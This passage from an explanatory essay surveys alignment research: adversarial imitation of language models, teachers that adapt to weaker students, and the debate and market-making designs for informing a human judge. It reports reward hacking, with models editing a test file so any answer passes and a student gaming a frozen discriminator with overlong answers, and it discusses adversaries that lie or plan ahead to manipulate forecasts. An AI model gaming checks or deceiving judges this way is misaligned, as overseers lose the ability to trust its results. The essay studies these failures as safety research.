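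Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) reached a similar view in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. They prove that in zero-sum games every stable Nash equilibrium is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium. Ordinary gradient training can settle at Stackelberg points that are not Nash equilibria, and in their GAN experiments the networks performed well at these points. They also propose an update in which the leader accounts for the follower's response, which removed the cycling.

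In the bridge example, if the evaluator incurs a small penalty for extreme weights, say half the square of the weight, its best weight equals the imitator's excess use of the bridge, *g*. An imitator that accounts for this response has a loss of *g*²/2, and can move straight towards *g* = 0 instead of circling around it.

A Stackelberg equilibrium makes the outcome of the imitation game stable, but it doesn't make the robot useful. With a fixed human who stacks fast, the robot's best choice as leader is still to drop every stack, because −0.20 is lower than 0.

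### What accommodation adds

If the overseer adapts, the target can become realizable, meaning that the imitator can reproduce it exactly. This is an inference from Farnia and Ozdaglar's result about fixed data. Suppose the overseer has an acceptable way of working that is realizable. Once the overseer adopts it, the result guarantees a Nash equilibrium between the imitator and the evaluator. The overseer has no reason to leave that equilibrium either, because the evaluator gives every output the same score and working differently would not raise it.

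In the one-dimensional example, the overseer would reduce the spread of their own work from 2 to 1, and the generator could then match it without randomising. If the generator's spread were too wide, the overseer would vary their work more. Similarly, a human who stacks slowly replaces a target the robot can't match with one it can.

Accommodation cannot help when no acceptable way of working is learnable, as when the customer needs the tower within five seconds. It may also fail when the imitator lacks information. For example, a driver could make their behaviour easier to copy by ignoring a traffic officer's gestures, but no sensible overseer would accept that.

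Using the same method is also not enough for an exact match. The overseer can choose to stack slowly but may be unable to reproduce the tremor of the robot's arm, and an evaluator with a sharp enough camera would notice the difference. The designer could then limit what the evaluator sees, as long as the evaluator can still recognise a bad tower.

Limited data cause a subtler problem. A generator can reach an equilibrium by reproducing its training samples exactly, but Farnia and Ozdaglar call this equilibrium uninteresting because the generator has only memorised the samples. Designers usually restrict generators in ways that prevent such memorising. So if an overseer records 500 towers being stacked slowly and then leaves, the imitator may learn to stack in the same way and still lose to an evaluator that has memorised the recordings. Memorising is much less useful to the evaluator if the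 overseer keeps supplying new demonstrations.

Accommodation gives the networks an equilibrium, but it may still be hard to reach because the networks can cycle around it or fall out of balance during training.

### Copying a stronger language model

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial imitation to language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only the text of its answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The small model, or student, is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a score.

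The discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. The student writes eight answers to each prompt and learns to favour those with higher scores. Although the discriminator learns from pairs, it scores each answer independently. This independent scoring resembles the graded scoring that removes the bad equilibrium from paired comparisons. This discriminator also worked better than one that classified answers one at a time, with scores of 48.9 and 47.9 respectively for the smallest Qwen student.

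The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers, which is behaviour cloning. GPT-4o graded answers to 500 held-out prompts. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
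| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The adversarial students also did better on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. Human annotators preferred the adversarial students' answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

These scores measure the quality of the answers as rated by GPT-4o, not their similarity to the teacher's. The largest student even outscored its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but this may only be because GPT-4o rates longer answers more highly. That student's answers averaged 439 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 319 for the fine-tuned student, so the fine-tuned student matched the teacher's length more closely. It also shared more short phrases with the teacher. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning copies wording while adversarial training captures overall style, which is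 plausible but hard to separate from the effect of length.

Their other experiments are more relevant to the imitation game. When they trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept adapting, the student showed no such behaviour during the run.

Training also worked better when the student and discriminator were evenly matched. Both networks go through a warm-up before the adversarial phase, in which the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, because the discriminator could tell the answers apart too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it fell to 49.0, slightly below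 plain fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size, but only 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Chi and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with an unrealizable target, in which a student limited to a single bell curve was trained to copy a teacher with several peaks. Fine-tuning spread the student over all the teacher's outputs, including the gaps between peaks. Adversarial training concentrated it on a part of the teacher's behaviour that it could reproduce. This is desirable if that part is good, but for the block-stacking robot it is the 5 per cent of attempts in which the human fails.

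### Demonstrations combined with a test of correctness

Damani and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a verifier, an automatic test of whether an output is correct. In their method, VARL, an output that fails the test earns zero reward. An output that passes earns the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human produced it. A robot trained this way would get no reward for a fallen pile, even if the pile looked like a human's work. It would get a small reward for a tower built slowly, as long as the evaluator wasn't certain that a robot had built it.

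The reward is the product of its two parts. If the discriminator is ideal and the model's correct outputs match the demonstrations perfectly, the discriminator's average estimate is one half. A model that passes 60 per cent of its tests would then average a reward of 0.30, while one that passes 80 per cent but whose outputs the discriminator always recognises as the model's would average 0.

They compared VARL with fine-tuning on the demonstrations, with reinforcement learning on the verifier alone, and with the discriminator alone.

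| Task | Demonstrations | Model | VARL's result | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | 22,000 human fixes | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits like those of humans | Similar accuracy, but it rewrote whole programs |
| Writing stories | 25,000 human stories | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of human ones |
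| Arithmetic puzzles with a test file that the model can edit | 15,000 puzzles with solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and about 1% of outputs cheated | Over 96% of outputs cheated |

An AI model, GPT-5.5, judged the stories, while the "verifier" during story training was another AI judge.

In the puzzles, a model can cheat by editing the test file so that any answer passes. About 10 per cent of o4-mini's demonstrations did this. VARL's model also began to cheat around step 30 and then stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that cheating had become common enough for the discriminator to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model. If so, the discriminator corrected the cheating, but this worked because most demonstrations were honest. If the model had cheated exactly as often as its demonstrator, the discriminator could not have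 used cheating to tell them apart.

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference for bug fixing. In the puzzles, it rewarded cheating, because an output still received the verifier's full point even when the discriminator detected the cheating.

Several precautions kept the networks balanced. The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps. After that, it updated only when its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80 per cent, so that it would not become too strong for the other network. Half of the model outputs it trained on came from a replay buffer of recent outputs, and half came from a second buffer holding a random sample of all outputs since the start. Training against past strategies in this way takes little extra compute.

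The discriminator also saw only model outputs that had passed the verifier. Otherwise it could have won by learning that broken programs come from the model, and the verifier already caught those. Instead, it had to learn how the model's correct programs differed from the human's. Meeting halfway has the evaluator both check correctness and tell the model's work from the human's, because it is meant for tasks with no automatic test.

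Damani and colleagues also control the discriminator's input. They remove the model's reasoning before comparing its bug fixes with human ones, because the human fixes contain no written reasoning. For stories, the discriminator receives a short description of plot, style and tone. When it received the full stories, it relied on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training. Hiding a difference from the evaluator enlarges the intersection without requiring anything of the human. But the designer has to know in advance which differences don't matter, whereas an accommodating overseer can respond to whatever the evaluator finds.

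These tests all come from the teams that invented the two methods and used models of at most 14 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues say that their engineering reduced instability but did not eliminate it. More importantly for meeting halfway, the demonstrators did not adapt. GPT-5-Chat, o4-mini, the programmers and the storytellers had all written their demonstrations before training began. GPT-5-Chat could have rewritten its answers in a form that a 3-billion-parameter model can reproduce, but the method did not include that step. The studies therefore test the imitator and the evaluator but not accommodation, which other experiments with adapting teachers address more directly.

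## Experiments with teachers that adapt to their students

Researchers in robotics and language modelling have built teachers that change their demonstrations to suit the learner, much as the overseer accommodates the imitator. They did this to train better students, not to test Christiano's game. Their teachers are programs, and most can read the learner's probabilities directly, so they don't need an evaluator to find where teacher and learner differ.

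### A coach that lowers the goal

The idea is older than both GANs and meeting halfway. He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, consider a learner that cannot match its expert, either because its policies are too simple or because the expert knows things the learner cannot infer. They replace the expert, which they call the oracle, with a coach. In each situation *s*, the coach demonstrates the action *a* with the highest value of

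λ × score(*s*, *a*) − *L*(*s*, *a*).

The score measures how strongly the learner's current policy favours the action, and the loss *L* measures how badly the action serves the task. The weight λ sets how much the coach favours actions the learner already prefers. When λ is zero, the coach chooses the same action as the oracle.

In an example with invented numbers, the block-stacking robot's fast stacking has a loss of 0, slow stacking 0.2 and a collapse 1. The robot's policy scores them 0, 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 1, subtracting each loss from its score gives fast stacking a value of 0, slow stacking 0.6 and a collapse −0.8, so the coach stacks slowly. The loss term keeps the coach from dropping the blocks just because the robot often does.

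But λ doesn't stay at 1. In the experiments it was zero in the first round, when the learner had no policy to consult, then 1, and after that it shrank by a factor of *e* each round. By the fourth round it is 0.14. If the robot's scores haven't changed, slow stacking is now worth −0.09 and the coach goes back to fast stacking, which this robot will never manage. Coaching suits a learner that is on its way to the oracle's level, whereas the overseer in meeting halfway may have to give up the faster method for good. (The algorithm does keep all the earlier demonstrations, and at the end it returns whichever policy did best on separate test cases, so it need not lose what the robot learned in the middle.)

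The theoretical advantage of coaching has a similar limit. Coaching builds on DAgger, a form of interactive imitation learning that retrains the learner on all the oracle's corrections so far. DAgger's guarantee includes a term for the smallest imitation error that any available policy achieves, and this term stays large when no available policy can match the oracle. He et al. prove the same guarantee with the coach's actions in place of the oracle's, which can make the term smaller. But their proof requires the coach to agree with the oracle in all but a small share of the rounds. Over many rounds, the two error terms therefore become nearly equal, at least for the same set of visited situations, and the advantage shrinks.

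The experiments concern a classifier that is penalized for each measurement it uses. A policy decides which measurement to take next and when to stop. The oracle has access to the right answer, so it picks revealing measurements from the start, when the learner cannot yet tell one case from another. On three public datasets, coaching earned a higher reward than DAgger in almost all settings. On handwritten digits, DAgger made one large improvement in the second round, while coaching improved more gradually and ended higher. Both remained far behind the oracle.

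*Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes a teacher that tracks the learner's progress and picks each next example to speed up learning, generally starting with easy examples and moving to harder ones. The teacher adapts the lessons to the learner but doesn't change what the learner is supposed to end up doing. If a robot couldn't stack fast, for example, such a teacher would show it better-chosen videos of fast stacking.

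### A teacher penalised for being hard to copy

The closest test of permanent accommodation comes from a robotics group at the University of Zurich. Robotics researchers often train a teacher in simulation by reinforcement learning, using information that a real robot won't have, such as exact distances to obstacles. A student that sees only camera images then learns to copy the teacher. But the teacher's best behaviour may rely on things the student cannot see. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train the two together so that the teacher learns behaviour the student can copy.

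They start from a known bound on how much worse the student can do:

*J*(teacher) − *J*(student) ≤ 2√2 × *r*<sub>max</sub> × √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here *J* is expected total reward, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. The quantity ε is an upper limit on the average KL divergence from the teacher's actions to the student's, in the situations the teacher visits. If the student acts exactly as the teacher does in those situations, the gap is zero.

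The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, two policies cannot differ by more than 200 *r*<sub>max</sub>, and the formula gives a smaller figure only when ε is below 0.00005. The bound is more useful as a guide to what to train for than as a guarantee of the result.

Designers usually reduce ε by improving the student. Messikommer and colleagues also change the teacher, training it to maximise its task reward minus the divergence. When they derive the update to the teacher's network that raises this quantity, they find two corrections.

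- The penalty subtracts the divergence from the teacher's reward at every step, so the teacher learns to stay out of situations where the student would act differently.
- The alignment gradient adjusts the teacher's network directly, moving its actions towards the student's in the situations it does visit.

Suppose both policies aim at some continuous movement and vary around it with the same spread σ. In one dimension, the divergence is then the squared distance between their aims divided by 2σ². If the aims are 0.2 apart, the divergence is 2 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.125 when σ is 0.4. The teacher's penalty is therefore largest when it confidently does what the student wouldn't. The teacher can reduce the penalty by varying its movements more, and the student may be able to learn some of those variations.

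Producing a camera image for every simulated step would be slow, so a third network, the proxy student, uses the teacher's information to predict what the student would do. In each training cycle, the teacher acts, collects penalised rewards, and then updates. The student then learns from the teacher on a sample of situations with images, while the proxy learns from the student. All three networks share their final layers, called the action decoder, and only the teacher's training on the task changes these layers.

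The arrangement departs from one of Christiano's rules, which requires the overseer to do the task acceptably and only then try to resemble the imitator. This teacher weighs the two aims against each other, so if the penalty for being hard to copy is large enough, it could prefer an easily copied failure to a success.

### A maze, a drone and a drawer

The first task is a grid with a maze in the middle. The teacher can tell safe path cells from lava, but the student sees both as "occupied". The teacher earns 10 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for each new path cell, so an ordinary teacher goes through the maze, and students that copy it fail. The student-informed teacher gives up the path rewards and walks around the outside, much as the overseer in the video game gives up the star. Its student reached the goal in every test run.

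In the second task, a small drone flies among four pillars. The teacher is given the pillars' positions, and the student has a camera with a limited field of view. In the third task, a robot arm opens a drawer and can block a nearby camera's view of the handle. The table gives the students' success rates, averaged over three training runs for the drone and five for the drawer.

| Method | Drone | Drawer |
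|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| HLRL: imitation gives way to the student's own rewards | 31% | 61% |
| COSIL: a learned weight balances imitation and reward | 30% | 56% |
| DWBC: teacher's and student's internal features move towards each other | 35% | 63% |
| Shared decoder, but the teacher ignores the student | 38% | 61% |
| Full method | 46% | 88% |

All the teachers succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, so their skill was not the problem. Taking account of the student changed how they behaved. The average angle between the drone's camera and its direction of flight fell from 63 degrees to 32, because the student can see the pillars when the camera points where the drone is flying. One drawer-opening teacher learned to lower part of the arm so that the handle stayed visible, and another learned to grasp the handle from above.

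Comparing the last two rows is the fair way to judge how much of this comes from accommodation. For the drawer the difference is 27 points, which is substantial. For the drone it is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 11 points among the runs without accommodation, so three runs are too few to establish much. The drone student still fails more than half the time.

The drawer task is also encouraging because the teacher that adapted to its student earned a higher total reward than the one that ignored its student. Messikommer and colleagues suggest that the adaptive teacher learned a single secure grasp, while the other made several attempts, which are hard to copy for a student that doesn't know exact positions.

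They also switched off the parts of the method one at a time. In the drawer task, the result was 61 per cent with neither part, 47 per cent with the penalty alone, 74 per cent with the alignment gradient alone, and 88 per cent with both. The penalty-only runs varied so much that 47 per cent is not clearly worse than 61 per cent. The lowest of the four penalty weights they tried gave the best result, 95 per cent.

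The most useful single part was the gradient, but it can't be used on a human overseer because it works by directly adjusting the teacher's network. A person has to learn from something more like the penalty, a report after each attempt of how far it was from what the learner would do. Christiano's suggestions, such as a new score after every edit or a computer search for nearby paths that fool the evaluator, are meant to give the person more direction than that. This experiment can't show whether they are enough, because its teacher never has to discover anything through an evaluator.

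### Hiding what the student cannot see

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, restrict the teacher's information without changing its reward. They assume that the teacher's and the student's observations of the same moment have a part in common and that each also has a private part. Two encoder networks learn to turn the observations into similar codes when they come from the same moment and different codes when they don't. Only the common part helps with this matching, so the codes should leave out the private parts. The teacher then learns the task from the codes alone. The encoders aren't trained on its rewards, because that could bring the private information back.

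The experiments tested the method in two simulated settings. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all eight cells around it, while the student sees only the three in front. A teacher can use this wider view to walk to the goal without turning its head, but a student that copies it walks into obstacles it hasn't seen. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where the boxes are, but the student has to look for them.

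| | TunnelVision: teacher | TunnelVision: student | CollectHealth: teacher | CollectHealth: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 19% | 100% | 47% |
| Penalty method of Messikommer and colleagues | 91% | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| Shared representation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The penalty method's teacher lost some of its own performance here because the method trades task performance for being easy to copy. In CollectHealth, its student gained only 4 points over plain copying. These figures come from the inventors of the rival method, who designed both settings to expose the problem, though they used the original code and chose the penalty weight that worked best. They report averages over at least five runs but no measure of spread.

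This is roughly like a person controlling a robot remotely while seeing only its camera feed. It closes a gap in information but doesn't help a model that is too small. It also removes the part of the game that makes the overseer unusual, because the teacher never looks for a method that both can manage and can use only methods based on what the student can see.

### Language models that write for weaker readers

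For language models, a demonstration is usually a written chain of reasoning, or trace, that leads to an answer. Small students can get worse by studying traces from a much stronger model. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The small model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 25.95 to 20.64.

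Their remedy uses the student to check the teacher's output one token at a time. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, generates the next token, which stays if the student gives it a probability of at least 1 per cent. Otherwise the student generates a replacement. Repeating the process produces several attempts at each problem, and the student trains only on the complete traces of correct attempts. The student replaced just 0.64 per cent of tokens, yet it scored 27.21 after training on these traces, compared with 20.34 after training on the same teacher's unedited traces.

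The improvement over the untrained student is small, about 1.3 points, so most of the benefit lies in avoiding harm. It also depends on the threshold. At 0.3 per cent, the student scored 24.45, lower than before training. The teacher alone could solve 234 of the 1,000 problems, but under the student's veto the pair produced correct traces for only 180. For the rest, Kim and colleagues used just the opening tokens of failed attempts. They also report that traces made for one student do not suit other models, so an overseer who adapts to one imitator might have to repeat the work for another.

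Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train the teacher itself to explain well. The teacher receives both the question and the correct solution, and writes an explanation that connects them. Its reward has two parts:

- how probable the student finds the correct solution after reading the explanation
- minus a penalty for each step that the teacher, knowing the solution, finds natural and the student, knowing only the question, does not.

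With the first part alone, the teacher could score well by repeating the solution. The second part lowers the score for this, because a student that hasn't seen the solution would not expect it to appear suddenly. Together, the parts resemble the overseer's duties to do the task properly and to do it as the imitator might.

The table compares students trained on these explanations with students trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces that another model had tidied up. Scores are averages over three tests in mathematics and science.

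| Student and number of problems | Before | R1 traces | Explanations by the 7-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

The advantage shrinks as the data grow, and on one set of coding problems the smaller student did slightly worse with the teacher's explanations than with R1's traces. The explanations also helped the 32-billion-parameter students, which is curious because the teacher was rewarded using a 7-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the explanations are clearer in general and not closely fitted to one reader. That would make them good teaching but less direct evidence about accommodation. The student also stayed fixed while the teacher trained, and Cetin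 and colleagues name training the two together as a next step.

Other recent methods adapt the teaching at different points. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (2025) first builds up the student's ability to solve problems and only then teaches it to write out its reasoning. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) reworks the teacher's traces, partly because a failed step can mislead later reasoning even after the teacher has backtracked. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) instead has a second model revise the student's own correct attempts. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes several candidates, and the method uses the student's probabilities to choose among them. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains a teacher to continue the student's unfinished reasoning, so that it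 learns to rescue the student's approach instead of starting over.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures how often a student can finish a correct solution after being shown part of it. If a student completes eight of ten attempts from the midpoint of one proof and one of ten from the midpoint of another, the first proof is the better one to demonstrate. A human overseer could also use this measurement to roughly estimate which of their methods the imitator can carry out, without waiting for the whole game to settle.

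In the other methods, the students' own probabilities or results, or a designer's rule, guide the teacher. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) instead has a generator rewrite the reasoning behind a strong model's answers in the style of the student's model family, while a critic tries to tell the rewritten reasoning from the family's own. The generator thus has the same aim as the overseer in meeting halfway, which is to pass for the learner's kind. Wang reports better coding results than with the strong model's original reasoning, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one run per setting by a single author who is also promoting a data service. The student takes no part in the contest between generator and critic and trains only after it ends.

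### No direct test with a person

None of these studies tests the full game with a human overseer. The adversarial training of language models lacks the adaptive teacher that these studies have, because its demonstrations never change.

| Study | Demonstrations adapt | Learner trains at the same time | A second AI judges | A person demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
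| Messikommer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mammadov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cetin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wang | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training of language models | No | Yes | Yes | Recordings only |

Taken together, the rows don't test the whole design. Accommodation helps when a program can calculate the divergence, but we can infer little from this about whether a person could find the same accommodation from an evaluator's verdicts. The two measures of closeness also differ, because a divergence between actions counts every difference in movement, including harmless ones, while an evaluator's verdict depends on which differences the evaluator has learned to notice. And six "yes" entries in the first column come from teachers that, unlike a person, can repeat a demonstration millions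 of times.

A first direct test could be small, with three groups of people teaching the same task to identical robots. One group would teach as they normally do, one would first read a one-page description of the robot's limits, and one would see an evaluator's scores as they teach. The most interesting comparison would be between the second and third groups. If the description helps the robots as much as the evaluator does, people can adapt to a machine without playing the game.

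## Designs in which two AI systems inform a human judge

An overseer who cannot demonstrate a task in a way that an AI could copy may still be able to judge answers, much as a patient can choose between two doctors' recommendations without having studied medicine. In the designs below, AI systems with conflicting payoffs advise one human, and the designer hopes that each system will point out what the others leave out.

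### Debate

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two systems argue for their answers in short statements and a human picks the winner. The judge follows an instruction such as "choose the one that said the most useful true thing", and each system is trained to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the designer can ask for an answer without running the debate.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both systems always choose their strongest reply, how it ends is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue.

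The hope is that in every Nash equilibrium both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because an opponent could easily win by refuting a lie. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that training stays near the equilibrium. Two honest systems never encounter lies from each other, so they might lose the ability to rebut them and then be beaten by the first dishonest system that training produces.

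The original experiment was a small one in which two programs competed to influence how an image classifier identified a handwritten digit, by revealing a few pixels of the image. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

People are too slow to judge every debate, so one proposal is to train a model to predict the human's verdict and use its predictions for most debates. In market making, such a prediction is the main output.

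### Market making

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this design in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will end up believing about a question. A second model, the adversary, writes text to change that forecast. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows.

1. The predictor reads the question and any texts so far, and gives the probability that the person will assign to "yes" after reading everything.
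2. The adversary, which can consult the predictor, writes a text that should shift this probability as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the new text and updates its forecast.
4. The two models repeat this until the forecast stops moving or they reach a limit.
5. The person reads all the texts and gives a probability.

The predictor's score depends on how close each forecast was to the person's final probability. The adversary's reward for each text is how far the forecast moved. After training, the designer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

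Take the question "Is the water from this well safe to drink?", with invented numbers.

| Round | Forecast before | Adversary's text | Forecast after | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | A laboratory found too much nitrate in March | 20% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20% | The owner fitted a filter in April, and the June test was clean | 85% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 85% | The filter needs a new cartridge every year | 80% | 0.05 |

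No further text moves the forecast, so play stops. The person reads the three texts and settles on 80 per cent.

With hindsight, 20 per cent was a bad forecast. The person would have distrusted the well after reading only the laboratory's result, but the predictor has to forecast the person's final belief, and the text about the filter was still to come. If the designer uses a logarithmic score, the predictor's loss is 1.33 for the 20 per cent forecast and 0.53 for the initial 70 per cent, compared with a minimum of 0.50 at 80 per cent. After enough practice on similar questions, the predictor should start at 80 per cent and stay there after the March result, because its forecast would already allow for the filter. The designer can then use the predictor alone, since its first answer takes account of arguments that nobody has written out.

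The adversary argued against the well, then for it, then slightly against it again. Unlike a debater, which has to defend one answer, the adversary can switch sides because its reward comes from correcting for whatever the predictor has overlooked, including the effect of its own earlier texts.

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. A share that pays $1 if the answer is yes might cost 70 cents, and a "no" share 30 cents. If a trader can lower the probability of yes to 20 per cent, a "no" share becomes worth 80 cents on average, a gain of 50 cents. If the trader can instead raise the probability to 85 per cent, a "yes" share gains 15 cents. The further the trader can move the probability from the price, the larger the gain. If the price does not move while such traders are active, it must already reflect anything they could do.

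### An adversary that doesn't plan ahead

The adversary must maximise only the reward for its next text, which Hubinger calls myopia. An adversary that maximised its total reward could release a little evidence for each side in turn to swing the forecast back and forth repeatedly. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano concluded that her scheme was untenable because the liar could collect more by dividing the information into ever smaller pieces.

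Hubinger regards the need for myopia as an advantage over debate. Debaters have to plan within a debate but must not plan across debates, so an inspector would have to determine how far ahead they plan. With market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign, and detecting whether a model plans ahead should be easier than measuring how far. He would add a training penalty whenever inspection suggests that either model is planning ahead, and the predictor would help the human inspect. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work.

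He also suggests a defence against lies. Each text would come with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote the text, and in later rounds the adversary could question that copy or examine its internal workings. If the March laboratory result were invented, exposing the invention would move the forecast a long way back, so the adversary would gain by exposing its own lie. A predictor that expected this would not react to the lie in the first place, so the adversary would gain nothing by lying.

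For open questions, the predictor assigns a probability to each answer the person might write. Hubinger thinks the result should then be at least as good as debate's, because the person's final belief must withstand every convincing position the adversary can find, not just the two chosen by the debaters.

### How much the judge has to take in

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that market making requires more of the person than debate does. A debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, whereas the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the texts without trusting whoever wrote them.

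His example is adding up a list of numbers when each argument may combine only two. With 1,024 numbers, a debater can state the total and the totals of the two halves. If the total is wrong but the two halves add up to it, one of the half-totals must be wrong, and the opponent points out which one. After ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, the person has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so they would need all 1,023 additions. In complexity theory terms, ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shah places market making in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check.

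Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own forecasts. For example, it could write that the predictor forecasts 2,400 for the first half of a list and 2,600 for the second, so the total is 5,000, and the person would check only the addition. If the predictor is right about short lists, the adversary can correct any mistake about a longer list, so the predictor becomes right about longer lists too.

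Shah doubted that training would get that far. Early on, the predictor is often wrong about the short lists too, and the person's answers would build on its mistakes. Errors can also support each other in a circle. If the predictor's answer to 2 + 5 is 8, the adversary can use this to argue that 8 − 5 = 2, and then use that to argue that 2 + 5 = 8. Training on sums can start with obviously simpler cases, but it is hard to say what the simpler cases are for a question like whether to build a dam. Shah acknowledged that in practice some other argument might usually break the circle.

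He also described a case in which the forecast may never settle on the truth. Suppose 620 of 1,000 coins show heads, and the person can look at one coin at a time and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. The person's estimate starts at 500, and each coin the adversary reveals moves it by half a head. If the adversary can reveal only ten coins and six show heads, the final estimate is 6 + 495 = 501. An adversary that reveals coins at random can keep moving the forecast and earning rewards, but it would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true answer from the start.

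Hubinger answered that an adversary is no longer myopic in his sense if it chooses its behaviour to influence what the predictor learns. Shah guessed that the training would not lead to true answers in the coin example, even with unlimited data. Neither reported a test.

### Whether the resting belief is true

Hubinger acknowledges that a belief no further text can change may still be false, because people might find some bad arguments more convincing than any good one, even after hearing every counterargument. For example, if most people could not give up the idea that clear water is clean, the forecast for a contaminated well would settle on "safe" even if both models did their jobs perfectly. He thinks the outcome is probably better than debate's but doesn't hold this view strongly.

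Some questions also take too long to settle. A commenter on the proposal imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people still argue about. If play stops after a fixed number of rounds, the forecast for such a question reflects whatever opinion the person holds at that point. Hubinger would train only until the forecast converges, but says he cannot predict what the model would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

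### Language models in both roles

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the back-and-forth with 16 language models. The same model played both roles. The predictor gave a judgement with its reasoning and a probability. The adversary wrote an argument to shift that probability as far as possible, and the predictor then judged again. This continued until the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another, or for at most ten judgements. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from the first judgement to the final one, in percentage points, for each family of models.

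| Model family | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | Moral common sense (ETHICS) | Justice (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 5 models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3, 7 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3, 4 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. The Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while GPT-4.1 gained at most 2.5 points and lost accuracy on two tests. Across all models and tests, accuracy fell in 22 of 80 cases. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most, perhaps because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones have fewer mistakes to correct.

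Gho and colleagues also claim up to 8 per cent higher accuracy than debate, but acknowledge that debate produced larger gains in some configurations.

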